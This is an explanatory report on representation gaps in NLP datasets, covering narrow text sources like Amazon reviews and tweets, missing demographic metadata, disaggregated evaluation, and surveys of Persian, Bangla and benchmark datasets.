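# Representation gaps in NLP datasets: narrow text sources and missing demographic information

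## What a text dataset records and what it leaves out

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computing that deals with human language, including translating, searching, classifying and generating text. Much of the field relies on datasets, which are large collections of texts that people have labeled. A label may give the mood of a review, the emotion in a tweet, or a judgment of whether a comment is hateful. Developers train a model on one part of the dataset, adjusting the model until its output agrees with the labels, then test it on a part they held back.

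The text in a dataset comes from a source, meaning a platform such as Twitter/X or an existing collection such as an online shop's reviews. The model is then used on a target population, the people and texts its developers want it to handle. The source and target population can differ considerably, and the dataset may contain little information that would reveal the difference. For example, Rooein, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring Subjective Tasks in Farsi* that most public Persian datasets for emotion, sentiment and toxicity come from social media or online shops, and that only two record traits such as age or gender. Such information about a text's author or the person who labelled it is called demographic metadata.

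### From a shop's website to a test score

SNAP's *Web data*, a collection that a Stanford research group put online, includes 34,686,770 Amazon reviews by 6,643,669 users, the latest from March 2013. Each record holds the product's ID, title and price, the reviewer's user ID and profile name, and the review's helpfulness votes, star rating, time, headline and text. It doesn't include the reviewer's age, gender or country, and the profile name is the closest it comes to describing the person.

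Xiang Zhang, a researcher at New York University, turned Amazon reviews from the same period into a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Amazon Review Polarity*, Zhang labelled reviews with one or two stars "negative" and those with four or five "positive", and discarded the three-star reviews. That left 3.6 million reviews for training and 400,000 for testing, with half of each set negative. Each review keeps only its title, text and label, which is 0 for the kettle review. On the card, the questions "Who are the source language producers?" and "Who are the annotators?" both have the placeholder "Needs More Information".

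A profile name is a weak clue to who somebody is, but without it researchers can infer less about reviewers. Sikdar, Sachdeva and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Gender Signals and Performance in Online Product Reviews*, used a slightly later Amazon collection that also had no gender field. They looked up the first word of each user name in a dictionary of over 40,000 first names, which sorted about 53% of 20.9 million reviewers into likely men and likely women. The rest had names like "Kindle Customer". They also trained a classifier to guess gender from the writing. It matched the name-based label for 75% of single reviews, and for 82% when they pooled each user's reviews. Researchers using the polarity file can't look up names or pool reviews by user.

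The newest Amazon collection, McAuley Lab's *Amazon Reviews'23*, is far larger, with 571.5 million reviews by 54.5 million users. It has no reviewer names either, only user IDs. By contrast, one sample product entry, for a packet of false toenails, lists brand, colour, size, style and material.

If the kettle review falls in the test part, the model reads it and outputs a label, and the result counts as one hit or one miss. Several scores summarise the hits and misses:

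- Accuracy is the share of all texts that the model labels correctly.
- Precision is the share of the texts marked negative by the model that really are negative.
- Recall is the share of the truly negative texts that the model marks negative.
- Macro F1 combines precision and recall into one number for each label (their harmonic mean) and averages those numbers with equal weight.
- Average precision, which researchers use for detecting a rare class, is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the model's threshold for flagging a text moves.

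Precision depends on prevalence, the share of texts that belong to the class being detected. So do macro F1 and average precision, which are calculated from precision. A classifier that catches 90% of negative reviews and wrongly flags 10% of positive ones has a precision of 0.90 when half the reviews are negative, but 0.50 when one in ten is. The polarity test set is half negative by design, whereas the reviewers in the collection that Sikdar and colleagues used gave 4.16 stars on average.

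None of these formulas accounts for who wrote a text. Macro F1 gives a rare label the same weight as a common one, but it doesn't do the same for groups of people who are rare in the data.

### Authors, annotators and people mentioned

A dataset involves people in three roles. The author wrote the text, the annotator labelled it, and the person mentioned is whoever it is about. The kettle review is unusual because its author and annotator are the same customer, whose own star rating supplies the label. For MirasOpinion, a large Persian collection of shop reviews, Rooein and colleagues describe how users of a Telegram bot marked each text positive, negative or neutral, so the label records how a stranger read the review. In the sample review on the polarity card, the person mentioned is a singer called Pat, who is praised by a fan but neither wrote nor labelled the text.

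It is useful to distinguish the people who wrote a dataset's texts from the people who labeled them, because the two groups introduce different faults, which need different checks. If few of the writers use a dialect, a model trained on the dataset may make errors on that dialect. Hovy and Prabhumoye (2021), in *Five sources of bias in natural language processing*, call this selection bias and distinguish it from label bias, which annotators introduce. For example, annotators who don't know a community's manners can mistake its harmless banter for hate speech. Hovy and Prabhumoye add that the two biases usually interact and can be hard to tell apart.

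Model faults that affect the people mentioned in a text are the easiest to test for, because the evidence is in the words. *A Survey of Race, Racism, and Anti-Racism in NLP* (Field et al., 2021) reports that classifiers for abusive language are more likely to flag texts that contain identity terms such as "black". A researcher can check for this without any metadata by putting different terms into a template sentence and comparing the outputs. But a model that passes this test on sentences about Black women could still fail on text written by Black women.

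### Coverage gaps and metadata gaps

A text dataset has a coverage gap when people or kinds of text in the target population are rare or absent in it. It has a metadata gap when it lacks the fields that would show whom it covers.

A dataset can have narrow sources or lack demographic information without having both problems. A random sample of everything that Portuguese speakers post in a year, stripped of all user details, would include every sizeable group, but nobody could tell which posts came from which group. In other datasets, coverage is narrow but the makers know how it is skewed. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, quote the makers of a dataset of volunteers from one university, who reported that ages were skewed towards typical college students and that the campus was largely white and Asian.

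Measuring how well a dataset covers each group requires a field that records group membership. *Explanatory Debiasing* (2025) treats coverage as a minimum number of samples per subgroup. In its medical example, 500 of 900 patient records are mild cases, 150 are moderate and 250 are severe, so the moderate cases fall short of a minimum of 200. Without the severity column, there would be no way to know this. A general description of the dataset's contributors, such as a data statement, would help a reader guess at coverage, but scoring a model by group requires knowing which texts belong to which group.

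The same arithmetic applies to test scores. Suppose group A wrote 95% of a test set and the model is right on 91% of those texts, while group B wrote 5% and the model is right on 71%. For 10,000 texts:

| Group | Texts | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,500 | 8,645 | 91% |
| B | 500 | 355 | 71% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,000 | 90% |

Without a group field, only the bottom row exists. The 20-point difference can't be worked out from the 90% average, which would be the same if the model got every one of B's texts wrong and 94.7% of A's right, or every one of B's right and 89.5% of A's. Developers also have little reason to look for a difference, since raising B's accuracy to 91% would raise the average by only one point. B's members are also badly placed to complain. As Hovy and Prabhumoye observe, output that is worse rather than absent becomes evident only by comparison, and an individual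 user has nobody else's results to compare with.

The remedy is disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting each group's score separately. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) describes it as a reporting standard in machine learning and recommends giving the worst group's result next to the average. It also warns that thirty human respondents cannot support a strong claim about a subgroup in either direction. By a rough calculation, an observed accuracy of 71% on 30 texts from group B has a 95% margin of error of about 16 points each way, compared with about 4 points on 500 texts. In the Amazon polarity test set, a group that wrote 5% of the reviews would have 20,000 of them, enough for a margin under one point, but the dataset has no column recording which group each reviewer belongs to.

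### What "representative" can mean

People who worry about such gaps often ask for "representative" data, but the word has several meanings. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace its statistical use to the 1890s, when the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiaer proposed surveying an "approximate miniature" of a population instead of counting everyone. Today it can mean typical, proportionate, inclusive, or little more than trustworthy.

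Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard use the terms reflection and coverage for the two meanings of "representative" that matter most for datasets. A sample reflects a population when each group has the same share in both. It covers the population when it includes every relevant group, whatever the shares. For testing a model, coverage requires enough data from each group to measure how the model performs on that group.

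Pollsters estimating a national total want reflection, a sample that matches the population's proportions. So do developers estimating how often a model will err overall once in use. But a proportional sample can include too few people from small groups. A sample of 1,000 Americans, for example, holds too few Muslims or Korean Americans for reliable estimates, according to Pew Research Center's *When surveying small populations, some approaches are more inclusive than others*. Evaluating how a model treats each group therefore requires coverage, with enough data from every group.

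Survey researchers can study a small group closely and still keep their national figures accurate by oversampling the group. Pew Research Center's *Oversampling is used to study small groups, not bias poll results* gives an example from 2016. A survey in March reached 291 Hispanic respondents, who made up 13% of the sample, close to their true share of 15%. In June, the pollsters interviewed 543, or 24% of the sample, and gave each of their answers less weight in the national figures. Both steps require knowing which respondents are Hispanic.

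Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard measured the effect of this choice using US census records from California. They trained models to predict income on two kinds of sample, each of 31,306 people. The sample that kept the state's proportions of age, sex and race gave a mean squared error of 0.7915, almost the same as the 0.7912 from training on the full data, which was five times as large. A sample that favoured people unlike their neighbours in the data gave a higher overall error, 0.8321. But the divergence between the incomes it predicted for White and for Native American people fell from 0.24 to 0.16 (zero would mean no divergence), and a second measure that allows for actual income also fell. Neither measure is an error rate for Native Americans, who made up 0.9% of the data, so the experiment does not show that predictions for them became more accurate.

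Text datasets are often built without a plan for which groups of people they should represent. *Representation in AI Evaluations* (Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 32 papers from a 2022 conference track on datasets. About a third built on existing datasets, nearly as many collected text or images from the web, and three explicitly considered groups of people when constructing the data. If someone tests a hate-speech detector on a random sample of Portuguese posts, most will be in Brazilian Portuguese, and there may be too few from Angola and Mozambique to measure how well it works on those varieties. The paper adds that collecting equal numbers would not fully solve the problem, because a thousand near-duplicates from Mozambique cover less of its speech than a thousand varied posts. In linguistics, *Representativeness in Corpus Design* similarly asks for text collections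 to cover "the full range of variability in a population" and puts defining that population ahead of sample size.

### When the texts change and when the labels change

Even a perfect sample represents only the population it was drawn from. *Predictive Representativity* (2025), which concerns skin-cancer detection, points out that representativeness in one population does not indicate how well a model will perform in another. A difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is later used on is called distribution shift. It comes in two forms. In what follows, x is a text and y is its label.

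In one form of distribution shift, p(x), the probability of encountering a given kind of text, changes. Books account for 37% of the reviews in the 2013 collection from SNAP and mobile phones for 0.2%, so a model trained on it and used by a phone shop will encounter words that were rare in its training data. The mix of reviews also changed over time. In the 2023 collection from McAuley Lab, books account for 5% and phones for almost 4%. The same kind of shift occurs with tweets when a detector trained mostly on Brazilian posts is used in Mozambique.

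In the other form, the probability of a label given the text, p(y|x), changes, so the same words now deserve a different label. Hovy and Prabhumoye give the example "That was a sick performance!", which expresses praise from a teenager and disgust from an octogenarian. Bergman and colleagues give a similar example for Portuguese tweets, the word "bicha", which means a queue in Portugal and is a slur in Brazil. The label can also depend on what the annotator knows. Field and colleagues cite an experiment in which annotators were less likely to call tweets in African American English offensive when they knew the probable dialect.

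p(y|x) can shift even if nobody changes how they speak. Suppose that 90% of teenagers who write the "sick" sentence mean it as praise, and 10% of octogenarians do. If teenagers wrote 80% of its occurrences in the training data, the sentence is positive 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), and a model will learn to label it positive. If octogenarians write 80% of its occurrences among the model's users, it is positive 26% of the time, and the model is usually wrong. Without an age field, the data can't show whether the writers changed or the meaning of the words did. With one, the model could have learned a separate rule for each age group, and both rules would still hold.

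A developer can detect a change in vocabulary from a sample of unlabelled text from the new setting. A change in p(y|x) alone is harder to detect because the words look the same as before, so the developer needs new labels from people who know what the writers meant.

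## Reviews that count the sources and the missing fields

To learn how common coverage gaps and metadata gaps are, reviewers have to go through datasets one at a time and note where the text came from and which fields the makers kept. Rooein and colleagues did this in 2025 for Persian, which has over 127 million speakers and 1.3 million Wikipedia articles. Researchers often class it as a "middle-resource" language, meaning one with a fair amount of available text. The survey is a good example of such a count because it is small enough to check by hand.

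### Fifteen Persian datasets

The survey covers three tasks: naming the emotion in a text, judging whether its sentiment is positive or negative, and detecting toxic language. All three are subjective, meaning reasonable people can disagree about the right label. Rooein and colleagues cite "aghlet kame" ("you're not very smart"), which may be taken as a joke between close friends but is offensive in a formal setting.

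To find papers, they combined 14 task keywords, such as "emotion detection", with four words for a dataset and two names for the language, Farsi and Persian. This made 112 search phrases, and they added another 28 without the dataset word. In the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP papers, they found only 12 papers, none of them about toxicity. They found 98 more on Google Scholar, where they took only the top ten results per search so they could check the publishers by hand. Of the 110 papers, 58 are about sentiment, 36 about emotion and 16 about toxicity.

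Rooein and colleagues classed 64 of these as dataset papers but found only 15 datasets that the public can get. Everything that follows about Persian therefore describes less than a quarter of the datasets in the literature they searched. The private ones may have better records than the public ones, or worse. Sorting the 15 by task and source gives this table:

| Source | Emotion | Sentiment | Toxicity | All |
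|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | 4 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Online shops | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Radio plays | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Chatbot conversations | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 5 | 3 | 15 |

The shop reviews come mostly from Digikala, Iran's largest online retailer. The sources also differ by task. All the toxicity data comes from tweets and Instagram comments, while nearly all the sentiment data comes from shop reviews. The only sentiment dataset from social media consists of 3,640 tweets that mix Persian with English, so researchers can't use public data to compare sentiment in ordinary Persian tweets with sentiment in reviews.

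Some of the table's entries overlap or mix sources. LearnArmanEmo, one of the four social media sets for emotion, merges two of the others, ArmanEmo and LetHerLearn. Without it there are 14 collections, 12 of them from social media or shops. Rooein and colleagues file ArmanEmo under social media and describe it as tweets, but Abaskohi, Sabri and Bahrak (2022) report in *Persian Emotion Detection using ParsBERT and Imbalanced Data Handling Approaches* that its raw material was 1.5 million texts from Twitter, 1 million from Instagram and 50,000 customer comments from the shop Digikala. The Digikala comments made up 2% of the raw material, but their share of the 7,000 or so labeled texts could be higher or lower.

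PHICAD, a toxicity dataset of 300,000 Instagram comments, contains more texts than the other 14 datasets combined. If all the public Persian data for these tasks were pooled, most of it would be Instagram comments.

Only two datasets record demographic traits. ShEMO, which is drawn from radio plays, records gender, and SAT, a set of chatbot conversations, records age and gender. Together they hold 8,600 items, about 1.6% of the total. ShEMO is a collection of speech, so the recorded gender is presumably the speaker's, and the speaker usually didn't write the line. SAT is therefore the only clear case of a public Persian dataset that records something about the people whose words it contains. Its makers could ask participants about themselves, whereas someone who collects tweets or Digikala reviews in bulk never meets the writers.

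Information about the annotators is scarce too. Rooein and colleagues found only three datasets with detailed documentation of the labelling, such as whether several people labelled each text and how much they agreed. For the rest, users can't tell whether an "offensive" label reflects a consensus or one person's opinion, or whose opinion it was.

### What the Persian model tests measured

Rooein and colleagues also tested models on nine of the datasets. Their main model was XLM-RoBERTa, a language model trained on text in about 100 languages. They trained a separate copy on each dataset's training set and scored it on that dataset's test set. The last column below gives the score of a classifier that guesses at random.

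| Dataset | Task | Source | Labels | Macro F1 | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmanEmo | Emotion | Mostly social media | 7 | 0.630 | 0.135 |
| LetHerLearn | Emotion | Tweets | 7 | 0.653 | 0.151 |
| EmoPars | Emotion | Tweets | 6 | 0.380 | 0.152 |
| Pars-ABSA | Sentiment | Shop reviews | 3 | 0.856 | 0.242 |
| SentiPers | Sentiment | Shop reviews | 5 | 0.564 | 0.199 |
| MirasOpinion | Sentiment | Shop reviews | 3 | 0.854 | 0.330 |
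| Phate | Toxicity | Tweets | 2 | 0.748 | 0.504 |
| Pars-OFF | Toxicity | Tweets | 2 | 0.854 | 0.491 |
| PHICAD | Toxicity | Instagram comments | 2 | 0.950 | 0.500 |

The scores run from 0.38 to 0.95, but they can't be used to rank the sources, for example by calling Instagram easy and tweets hard, because the datasets have different tasks and different numbers of labels. A model choosing between "hateful" and "normal" gets about 0.5 by guessing, while one choosing among seven emotions gets about 0.15. The LetHerLearn model scored 0.50 above guessing and the Phate model only 0.24 above it, although Phate has the higher score. SentiPers and MirasOpinion both contain Digikala reviews, yet their scores differ by 0.29. One has a five-point scale, including "very negative" and "very positive", and the other has three labels.

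Results on EmoPars depend heavily on how researchers use its labels. For each of its 30,000 tweets, the dataset records how many of five annotators saw each emotion. Rooein and colleagues kept only the 5,226 tweets in which just one emotion got any votes, and their model scored 0.38. Abaskohi and colleagues reported a macro F1 of 0.76 on the same dataset. They mostly treated each emotion as a separate yes-or-no question, left out the tweets on which two or three of the five annotators had voted yes, and added altered copies of tweets with rare emotions.

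Part of that difference arises because a yes-or-no question is easier to guess, and part because they removed the hard cases, which were the tweets annotators disagreed on. For a subjective task, those are the tweets where knowing who the annotators were would help most.

The tests also don't show whether a Persian model works on text from other sources. Each copy of XLM-RoBERTa was trained and tested on a single dataset, with one platform, one collection method and one set of label rules, so a model trained on Digikala reviews was never tested on tweets. Rooein and colleagues reasonably warn that the narrow sources "may limit the generalizability of models", but their experiments neither confirm nor refute this.

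One side experiment tested the effect of naming the source. The team had three openly available language models classify the sentiment of the reviews in MirasOpinion without any training on them, using one prompt that left out the source and another that identified it as Digikala. Naming the shop raised macro F1 from 0.50 to 0.77 for Mixtral and from 0.46 to 0.64 for Llama 3, but lowered it from 0.48 to 0.36 for Qwen2. These numbers are too unreliable to show that the source affects a model's predictions, which would be an interesting result. The paper's main results are meant to use the same prompt on the same data, yet there Qwen2 scores 0.68 and Mixtral 0.61.

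ShEMO and SAT, the only datasets with demographic fields, aren't among the nine the paper used. Rooein and colleagues had sensible reasons for leaving them out. A transcript of ShEMO loses much of the emotion in a voice, and SAT has too many emotion labels. Without them, the paper could not report separate scores for women and men or for any age group.

### Shop reviews in Bangla

Research on Bangla, the main language of Bangladesh, similarly relies on one shop. *BanglaASTE* (Islam and Ahmed, 2025) describes a dataset of 3,345 reviews for a model that identifies which product feature a customer is discussing and what the customer thinks of it. Daraz, one of the country's biggest online shops, supplied 2,431 of the reviews (73%). Another 467 came from Facebook and 273 from the shop Rokomari.

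*Enhancing Sentiment Analysis in Bengali Texts* (Mahmud, Mahmud and Rashid, 2024) uses 15,194 reviews, all from Daraz, and 88% of them are positive. *LLM Based Sentiment Classification From Bangladesh E-Commerce Reviews* (Tabassum, 2025) uses part of a collection of 78,130 reviews from Daraz and a second shop, Pickaboo. The collection's columns are the rating, the review, the product's name and category, the emotion, the sentiment and the data source, so a user can look up which shop a review came from but nothing about the customer.

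Three datasets are too few to represent Bangla datasets as a whole, and a narrow source isn't always a fault. For a shop that wants to sort its own customers' comments, those comments are the right training data. A narrow source becomes a problem when the dataset's stated purpose is wider. Islam and Ahmed mostly present their work as a tool for analysing product reviews, which fits what they collected. But Mahmud and colleagues hope that their reviews from a single shop can serve as a foundation for Bengali sentiment models in general.

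### Amazon reviews and tweets in the embedding benchmarks

The best places to look in English are benchmarks that combine many datasets. The most prominent is the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), which ranks embedding models. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and search engines and chatbots use these lists to find relevant documents. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model*, a comparison from July 2026, calls MTEB "the de facto reference leaderboard" for such models. Developers who want to rank well on it have a reason to do well on whatever text it contains.

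MTEB's public catalogue *Classification* lists 472 tasks in which a model must sort texts into categories. At least seven of them derive from three collections of Amazon reviews. One is Zhang's polarity dataset, and another asks a model to spot statements about things that didn't happen, such as a customer wishing they had liked a product. The catalogue also includes tweets in Arabic, Danish and a dozen African languages, and reviews from the Polish marketplace Allegro.

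The total of 472 overstates the variety because many datasets appear twice, once in their original form and once with errors corrected, and others are translations. Three of the seven Amazon tasks are labelled Vietnamese, but they consist of reviews that a language model translated into Vietnamese. A count by language would include them even though no Vietnamese customer wrote them.

Each entry in the catalogue has the same six fields: task category, score, languages, domains, annotation creators and sample creation. The annotation creators field holds values like "human-annotated", "expert-annotated" and "derived" rather than details about the annotators. The polarity dataset is marked "derived" because its labels come from star ratings. The catalogue has no standard place to record anyone's age, gender or country, so it would omit this information even if a dataset included it.

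Reviews and tweets carry more weight in some benchmarks than in others. *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026) reports that the current English version of MTEB has 41 datasets in seven types of task. Classification is only one of those types, and search tasks use quite different material, such as scientific papers, so the benchmark as a whole covers more than Amazon and Twitter text.

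Tweets and reviews make up a larger share of the data where the task concerns opinions and feelings. MTEB's *Available Benchmarks* lists HUME, which compares models with human annotators and has four classification tasks: emotion, toxic conversations, sentiment in tweets and sentiment in several languages. The emotion set also consists of tweets, according to the page for an early release, MTEB's *Massive Text Embedding Benchmark*. In the Japanese benchmark JMTEB, two of the seven classification tasks use Amazon reviews.

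Newer benchmarks are harder, but they don't necessarily draw on a wider range of sources. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) reports scores on existing datasets and on harder versions of them. Four of the models it covers scored between 88% and 92% on a task about counterfactual statements in Amazon reviews, and between 86% and 88% on the harder version. The harder version is a stricter test, but it is still based on Amazon reviews.

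Quality checks don't necessarily catch a narrow source either. The volunteers who built MMTEB, the multilingual expansion behind the current versions, ran two models on each proposed task and looked more closely if the scores were near random, near perfect or about the same for both (*MMTEB*, 2025). This is a good way to find broken data, but a dataset drawn entirely from one shop's customers could easily pass.

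*FaMTEB* (Zinvandi, Alikhani and colleagues, 2025), the Persian benchmark in the family, takes a different approach to scarce data. It combines 24 existing datasets with 39 new ones, for a total of 63. The existing sentiment datasets use comments from Digikala and from SnappFood, a food delivery service, and one is a reworked version of SentiPers. Of the new datasets, the team collected four from the web, translated 16 from English and generated 19 with the language model GPT-4o-mini.

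The generated datasets include conversations between a chatbot and an imaginary user whose tone is formal, casual, childish, aggressive or "street-style". They add topics and registers that shop reviews lack. But GPT-4o-mini generated the childish messages, so they have no human author whose age could be recorded. Better record-keeping can't close the metadata gap for such data, and a good score on these messages is weak evidence of how well a model handles what Persian-speaking children write.

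### Countries in 13,462 dataset records

The widest count so far deals with countries. For *AtlasNLP*, Nwatu, Amare and colleagues (2026) searched the ACL Anthology for papers that introduce, extend or compile a dataset. For each one, they tried to identify the represented country, where the people or texts in the dataset come from, and the producer country, where its makers work. They released 13,462 records in August 2026.

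They could identify the producer country, where a dataset's makers work, for 98.2% of the records, since authors print their affiliations on their papers. For the represented country, whose people the data represents, they required direct evidence, such as a statement that the participants lived in Kenya, and found it for 18.2%. Allowing indirect evidence, such as texts being in Egyptian Arabic, raised the figure to 26.0%. A widely spoken language such as English or Spanish didn't count as evidence of any country.

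The reliability of these figures depends on the extraction, which was automated because there were too many papers to read by hand. Nwatu and colleagues started with 119,963 entries in the Anthology. A small language model compared titles and abstracts with the sentence "This paper proposes a dataset" and picked out 20,277 candidates. GPT-4o-mini then filled in a form for each candidate from the full paper, supporting its entries with page numbers and short quotations. This produced 18,035 records.

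Human reviewers checked a random 400 of them and judged the country wrong in 187. One dialogue dataset had been assigned to the United States because its creators worked at the University of Pittsburgh, although the paper described the participants only as native English speakers. The team tightened the rules and ran all 18,035 papers through a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini. A separate step then checked each proposed country without access to the earlier answers. The rerun removed 177 of the 187 wrong assignments from the list of explicit countries. It also removed over 4,000 papers that had only reused somebody else's dataset.

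As a further check, collaborators compiled 1,480 entries by hand, and the team matched 225 of these to records in the automatic collection. The collaborators had found explicit evidence of a country for 181 of the 225, but the automatic method identified a country for only 87 of those 181 (48%). Of the countries it identified, 94.7% agreed with the hand-made list.

If the method missed explicit countries at the same rate everywhere, the true share of papers that state a country would be nearer 38% than 18%. That's a rough calculation, because the collaborators deliberately looked for datasets from neglected countries, and those may state their origins more clearly than most. The 400-record check also suggests that 18% is too low. Human reviewers found no supported country for 98 (34%) of the 287 records that were real dataset contributions, while the finished atlas has no country for 74%.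 The 18.2% is best treated as a lower limit on the share of papers that state a country.

Nwatu and colleagues also arranged the explicit records in a grid of 197 countries by 30 tasks, such as translation or question answering, and found that 79.2% of the cells were empty. The records yield only 4,421 pairings of a dataset with a country, so a quarter of the 5,910 cells would be empty even if researchers had spread their work as evenly as possible. The rest are empty because the pairings are concentrated in certain countries and tasks. Five countries (the United States, China, India, the United Kingdom and Germany) account for 36% of the pairings, and 39 countries have none.

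English appears in 71% of the records without a country, compared with 50% of those with an explicit one, so the countries aren't missing at random. An author who collects text in Amharic is likely to mention Ethiopia, while one collecting English tweets may not think to mention a country. The atlas may therefore understate how much of the data comes from the large English-speaking countries.

When a dataset doesn't state its country, its language is a poor substitute, though better for some languages than others. China accounts for 89% of the pairings for Chinese datasets. Brazil and Portugal together account for about 69% for Portuguese, and the United States, the United Kingdom and India together account for about half for English.

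The location of a dataset's makers is also an unreliable substitute, because it often differs from the country the data represents. For 39 of the 62 countries with enough records to compare, most datasets were made entirely by institutions abroad. Only 11% of the datasets about Egypt had an Egyptian institution among the producers, compared with 75% for China. Foreign authorship doesn't make a dataset bad, and some of these researchers may well be Egyptians working elsewhere.

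Only seven of the 15 public datasets in the Persian survey appeared in the ACL Anthology, and none of the three toxicity datasets did. An atlas built on the Anthology alone could therefore show an empty cell for toxicity in Iran even though researchers had published toxicity datasets elsewhere. Nwatu and colleagues likewise treat low numbers as gaps in the Anthology's documentation, not as proof that a country lacks data.

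Even a complete atlas would only describe each dataset as a whole. A developer who knows just that a set of tweets comes from Nigeria cannot compare a model's errors on younger and older Nigerians.

### What developers had in 2022

An older paper, *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation* (Zhou, Daumé III and colleagues, 2022), surveyed 61 people who built or studied text-generation systems. Only 18% always or often had demographic information about the people who wrote or annotated the datasets they used. Among those who paid crowdworkers to judge a system's output, 30% always or often had this information about the crowdworkers.

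This 18% is a share of people, so its closeness to the 18.2% in AtlasNLP, which is a share of dataset records, is a coincidence. The 2022 figure represents about eleven respondents, whom Zhou and colleagues recruited through emails, social media and word of mouth. Most worked in research, and the researchers call their percentages "only indicative". The percentages also date from before chatbots became a mass product, so they aren't a guide to current practice.

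In the same survey, 59% of respondents also said they always or often reused datasets created for a different task, which helps to explain why missing fields persist. The people who need to know who wrote a text often did not collect it, and by the time they need that information, there may be nobody who can supply it.

### What counting can't settle

A dataset can include a group even if it has no field identifying that group. The 93,868 reviews in MirasOpinion could cover Iranian shoppers well or badly. SAT records age and gender but may still have too few older participants to test a model on.

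A count also doesn't measure harm. A model built from a single shop's reviews might fail on tweets or work almost as well on them, and it might or might not make more mistakes on some groups' writing. To find out, researchers have to run a model on text it wasn't built for, as HateDay did with a sample of one day's tweets, or compare its errors across groups of authors they can identify.

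## Studies of who writes tweets, comments and reviews

A dataset of tweets includes a person's words only if that person is online, has a Twitter/X account, posts publicly, and writes something that the collector's search picks up before anyone deletes it. People drop out at each step, and not at random, so even a dataset of millions of posts can come from authors quite unlike the target population.

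### Getting online and opening an account

About 76% of the world's population uses the internet, according to the United Nations agency for digital technologies (ITU, 2026). The share is 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones, 79% among men and 74% among women, and 82% in cities and 63% in rural areas. These gaps matter a lot for a model meant to sort what patients say at a rural clinic, but hardly at all for a filter used only on online comments.

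People who are online then choose which platforms to use. The latest US figures come from Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Use of Social Media in 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,511 adults. It found that 18% of adults use X, down from 21% a year earlier. The table gives Pew's figures for three platforms, as the percentage of each group who ever use each one.

| Group | YouTube | TikTok | X |
|---|---|---|---|
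| Men | 85 | 31 | 23 |
| Women | 83 | 43 | 14 |
| Aged 18–29 | 95 | 65 | 31 |
| Aged 30–49 | 91 | 45 | 20 |
| Aged 50–64 | 85 | 31 | 17 |
| Aged 65 and over | 65 | 11 | 7 |
| High school or less | 77 | 43 | 14 |
| Some college | 87 | 42 | 20 |
| College graduates | 90 | 28 | 22 |

X attracts men and graduates, while TikTok attracts women and people without a degree. Assuming the population has as many men as women, about 62% of X's users are men and 58% of TikTok's are women. Adding Reddit posts to a collection of tweets wouldn't balance it, since Törnberg (2025) found in *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* that Reddit's users are also disproportionately male and highly educated.

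The Iranian state blocks many foreign platforms, which also limits who can post on them. Filterwatch's *A Fraying Connection* (2026), a report from a group that monitors Iranian internet censorship, cites a June 2026 poll of 4,060 people aged 15 and over. Among internet users, 74.4% relied on VPNs or similar tools to get around the blocking. The 24% who used only domestic platforms can't appear in a dataset of tweets or Instagram comments.

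Atlantic Council's *Iranians on Social Media* (2022) reports a February 2021 poll in which 2% of Iranians used Twitter and 45.3% used Instagram. Iran International's *State-backed poll shows most Iranian students use foreign social media* describes a later poll of students, in which 23.5% used X daily and 89.5% used Telegram. The true figures could be higher, since people may not admit to a pollster with state ties that they visit a blocked site. Polls of Iranians also miss Persian speakers abroad, who tweet too. Still, two of the three public Persian toxicity datasets consist of tweets, and the people who wrote them probably don't resemble Iranians in general.

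### A minority of users write most of the posts

Many social media users don't post or comment. In the UK, 49% of adults on social media post, share or comment, according to the communications regulator Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026). The figure was 61% in 2024, but Ofcom changed its survey method in between and describes the trend as only indicative.

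A minority of Twitter users write most of the tweets. Pew Research Center (2019) asked a panel of US adults for their Twitter accounts and counted their tweets. The most active 10% of users had written 80% of the tweets, or 36 times as many per person as the other 90%. A second Pew study found that the most active 25% produced 97% of tweets, including retweets and replies, from June to September 2021.

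The most active users can also differ from the rest in ways that a survey of users would not show. In the 2019 study, they were mostly women and were more likely than other users to say they regularly tweeted about politics. A developer who saw a male majority in the platform's user statistics and assumed that men wrote most of the text could have been wrong.

The mix of authors also changes over time. Törnberg used two large US election surveys to estimate who writes the political posts on Twitter/X. In 2020, Democratic voters led Republican voters by about 45 percentage points. By 2024, Republicans had a modest lead, a swing of roughly 50 points, even though the platform's users as a whole still leaned slightly Democratic. These estimates are rough because Törnberg converted survey answers into monthly counts, treating "multiple times per day" as 20 posts, but the conversion alone can't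 explain such a large swing. Readers therefore can't infer much about the authors' politics from a dataset described as "Twitter" unless the description also gives a date.

### When a classifier learns the author

The best-known case of concentrated authorship is a set of 16,914 tweets labeled for racism and sexism, which Waseem and Hovy released in 2016. It became a standard test for hate-speech detectors. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) reported in *Detection of Abusive Language* that one account had written 99% of the racist tweets and two accounts had written over 70% of the sexist ones.

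Developers usually split a dataset at random, so tweets from these accounts appeared in both the training part and the test part. A model could score well by learning one person's favorite topics and phrases, without learning much about racism. Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, retested leading models with each author's tweets kept in only one part, and the scores fell sharply.

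Dataset builders began to address this old problem with two fairly simple precautions. They capped the number of posts from any one account and kept authors in the test set out of the training set. Both precautions require an author ID, which can be an arbitrary number instead of a name. The Amazon polarity dataset has no author IDs, so nobody can check whether the same prolific reviewers appear in both its training and test sets.

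### What the collector's search finds, and what has already gone

How collectors choose posts also affects what a dataset contains. A random sample of posts comes mostly from the busiest accounts. Taking 50 posts from each account gives authors equal weight but leaves out everyone who has written fewer than 50. Searching for slurs misses politely worded abuse.

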